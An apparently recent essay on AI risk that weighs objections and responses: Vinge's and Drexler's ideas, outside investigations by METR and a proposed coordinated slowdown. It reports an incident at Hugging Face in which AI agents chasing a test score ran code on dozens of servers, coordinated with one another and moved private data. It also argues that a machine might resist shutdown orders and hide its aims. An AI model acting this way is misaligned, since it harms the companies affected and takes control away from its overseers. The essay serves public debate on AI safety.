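According to Shivam, the University of Toronto economist Ajay Agrawal told Business Insider that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they display comes from the people who set their objectives. If he is right, a machine might be badly designed, but it could not turn against anyone.

Agrawal may be right that machines have no desires, but the argument for danger needs only a system that keeps steering towards an outcome. Words like "wanted" and "concluded" here describe what the agents wrote and did, not what they felt, if they felt anything. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but intruders still ran code on dozens of the company's servers. Humans did supply the objective, a good score on a test, but had not foreseen what the agents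 would do to get it.

Agrawal's point counts against some of the more lurid predictions. Humans evolved to compete for status and territory, but a machine would not necessarily have those drives. If a machine seeks power only because power helps with a task, people may be able to change or limit the task, or tell the machine when to stop.

Another objection is that people already depend on experts and institutions they can't follow. Few passengers could check an aircraft designer's calculations, and few patients could explain how their anaesthetic works. Yet passengers and patients are mostly safe, so a user's inability to understand something can't be enough to make it dangerous.

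Airline passengers who don't understand the aircraft depend for their safety on other people who do. Rival engineers and government inspectors can check the designer's calculations, and a court can hear their evidence if the aircraft crashes. The designer also flies on aircraft, fears prison and wants much the same things from life as the passengers. If no specialist could follow a machine's reasoning, no inspector could check it. A court could order people to switch the machine off, but that threat would deter the machine only if staying on served its aims, and then it would also have a reason to stop them from carrying out the order.

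A good safety record would still be some evidence that such a machine was safe. Pilots trust an autopilot partly because it has flown safely for many years. But a record is evidence mainly about similar situations, so if a machine had never been able to resist correction, its record would not show whether it would resist once it could.

People might instead use AI systems to inspect other AI systems. The Hugging Face incident is discouraging because agents that were supposed to be isolated worked together and did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. It also offers some hope, because a few agents left the message board after recognising the activity as unethical, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. An inspector would have to behave like those few, and people would need good reason to expect it to.

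### What the proposed responses assume

The engineer Eric Drexler suggested keeping superhuman machines behind physical barriers, or building rules into them, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought both would fail. He used the story of the prisoner with the slow-thinking masters to argue against barriers. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

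Vinge was more interested in amplifying human intelligence. If people became as capable as the machines, they could follow the machines' reasoning and would still remember what it was like to be ordinary humans. He had hoped to find that this was clearly safer, but wrote that about all he could be sure of was that the idea deserved consideration and might provide more options. One of his reviewers had warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans also evolved as rivals over millions of years, and Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human. Relying on amplification therefore means assuming that the people who get it will keep good motives and share it widely.

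Another proposal is to let outsiders examine AI systems inside the companies that build them. Ó hÉigeartaigh wants more of this before something goes wrong, not only afterwards. METR's investigation at OpenAI gave the public a much more detailed account of the agents' motives, but its three researchers had only six days on the premises and could not run the model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could redact any information that was not already public, although METR reported that it had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

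The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and would require deep access. Outside evaluation depends on companies granting such access and on evaluators recognising bad aims when they see the evidence. If evaluators arrive only after an incident, it also depends on dangerous systems giving some warning. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal opinion, but the worry is reasonable because a more capable system could be better at hiding.

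The remaining option is to slow development until understanding catches up. In July more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia asked governments to prepare ways to do this in case automated AI research starts to move faster than institutions can track. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, explained that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Vinge made a similar point in 1993, when he argued that laws against thinking machines would only ensure that someone else built them first.

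OpenAI's behaviour after the breach is a partial counterexample. It paused some of its training and put its largest planned run on hold while it tested new safeguards, and it reported significant costs and delays. A company will sometimes stop on its own, at least for a while and after a public failure. A longer slowdown would probably require rivals to agree and to have a way to check each other's compliance.

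It would also require people to use the extra time well. They could read more transcripts, repair broken tests and respond to alerts they had missed. But researchers don't yet have a reliable way to recognise a hidden aim in a capable model, and governments would have to decide whether to keep waiting without knowing if finding a method would take one year or fifty years.
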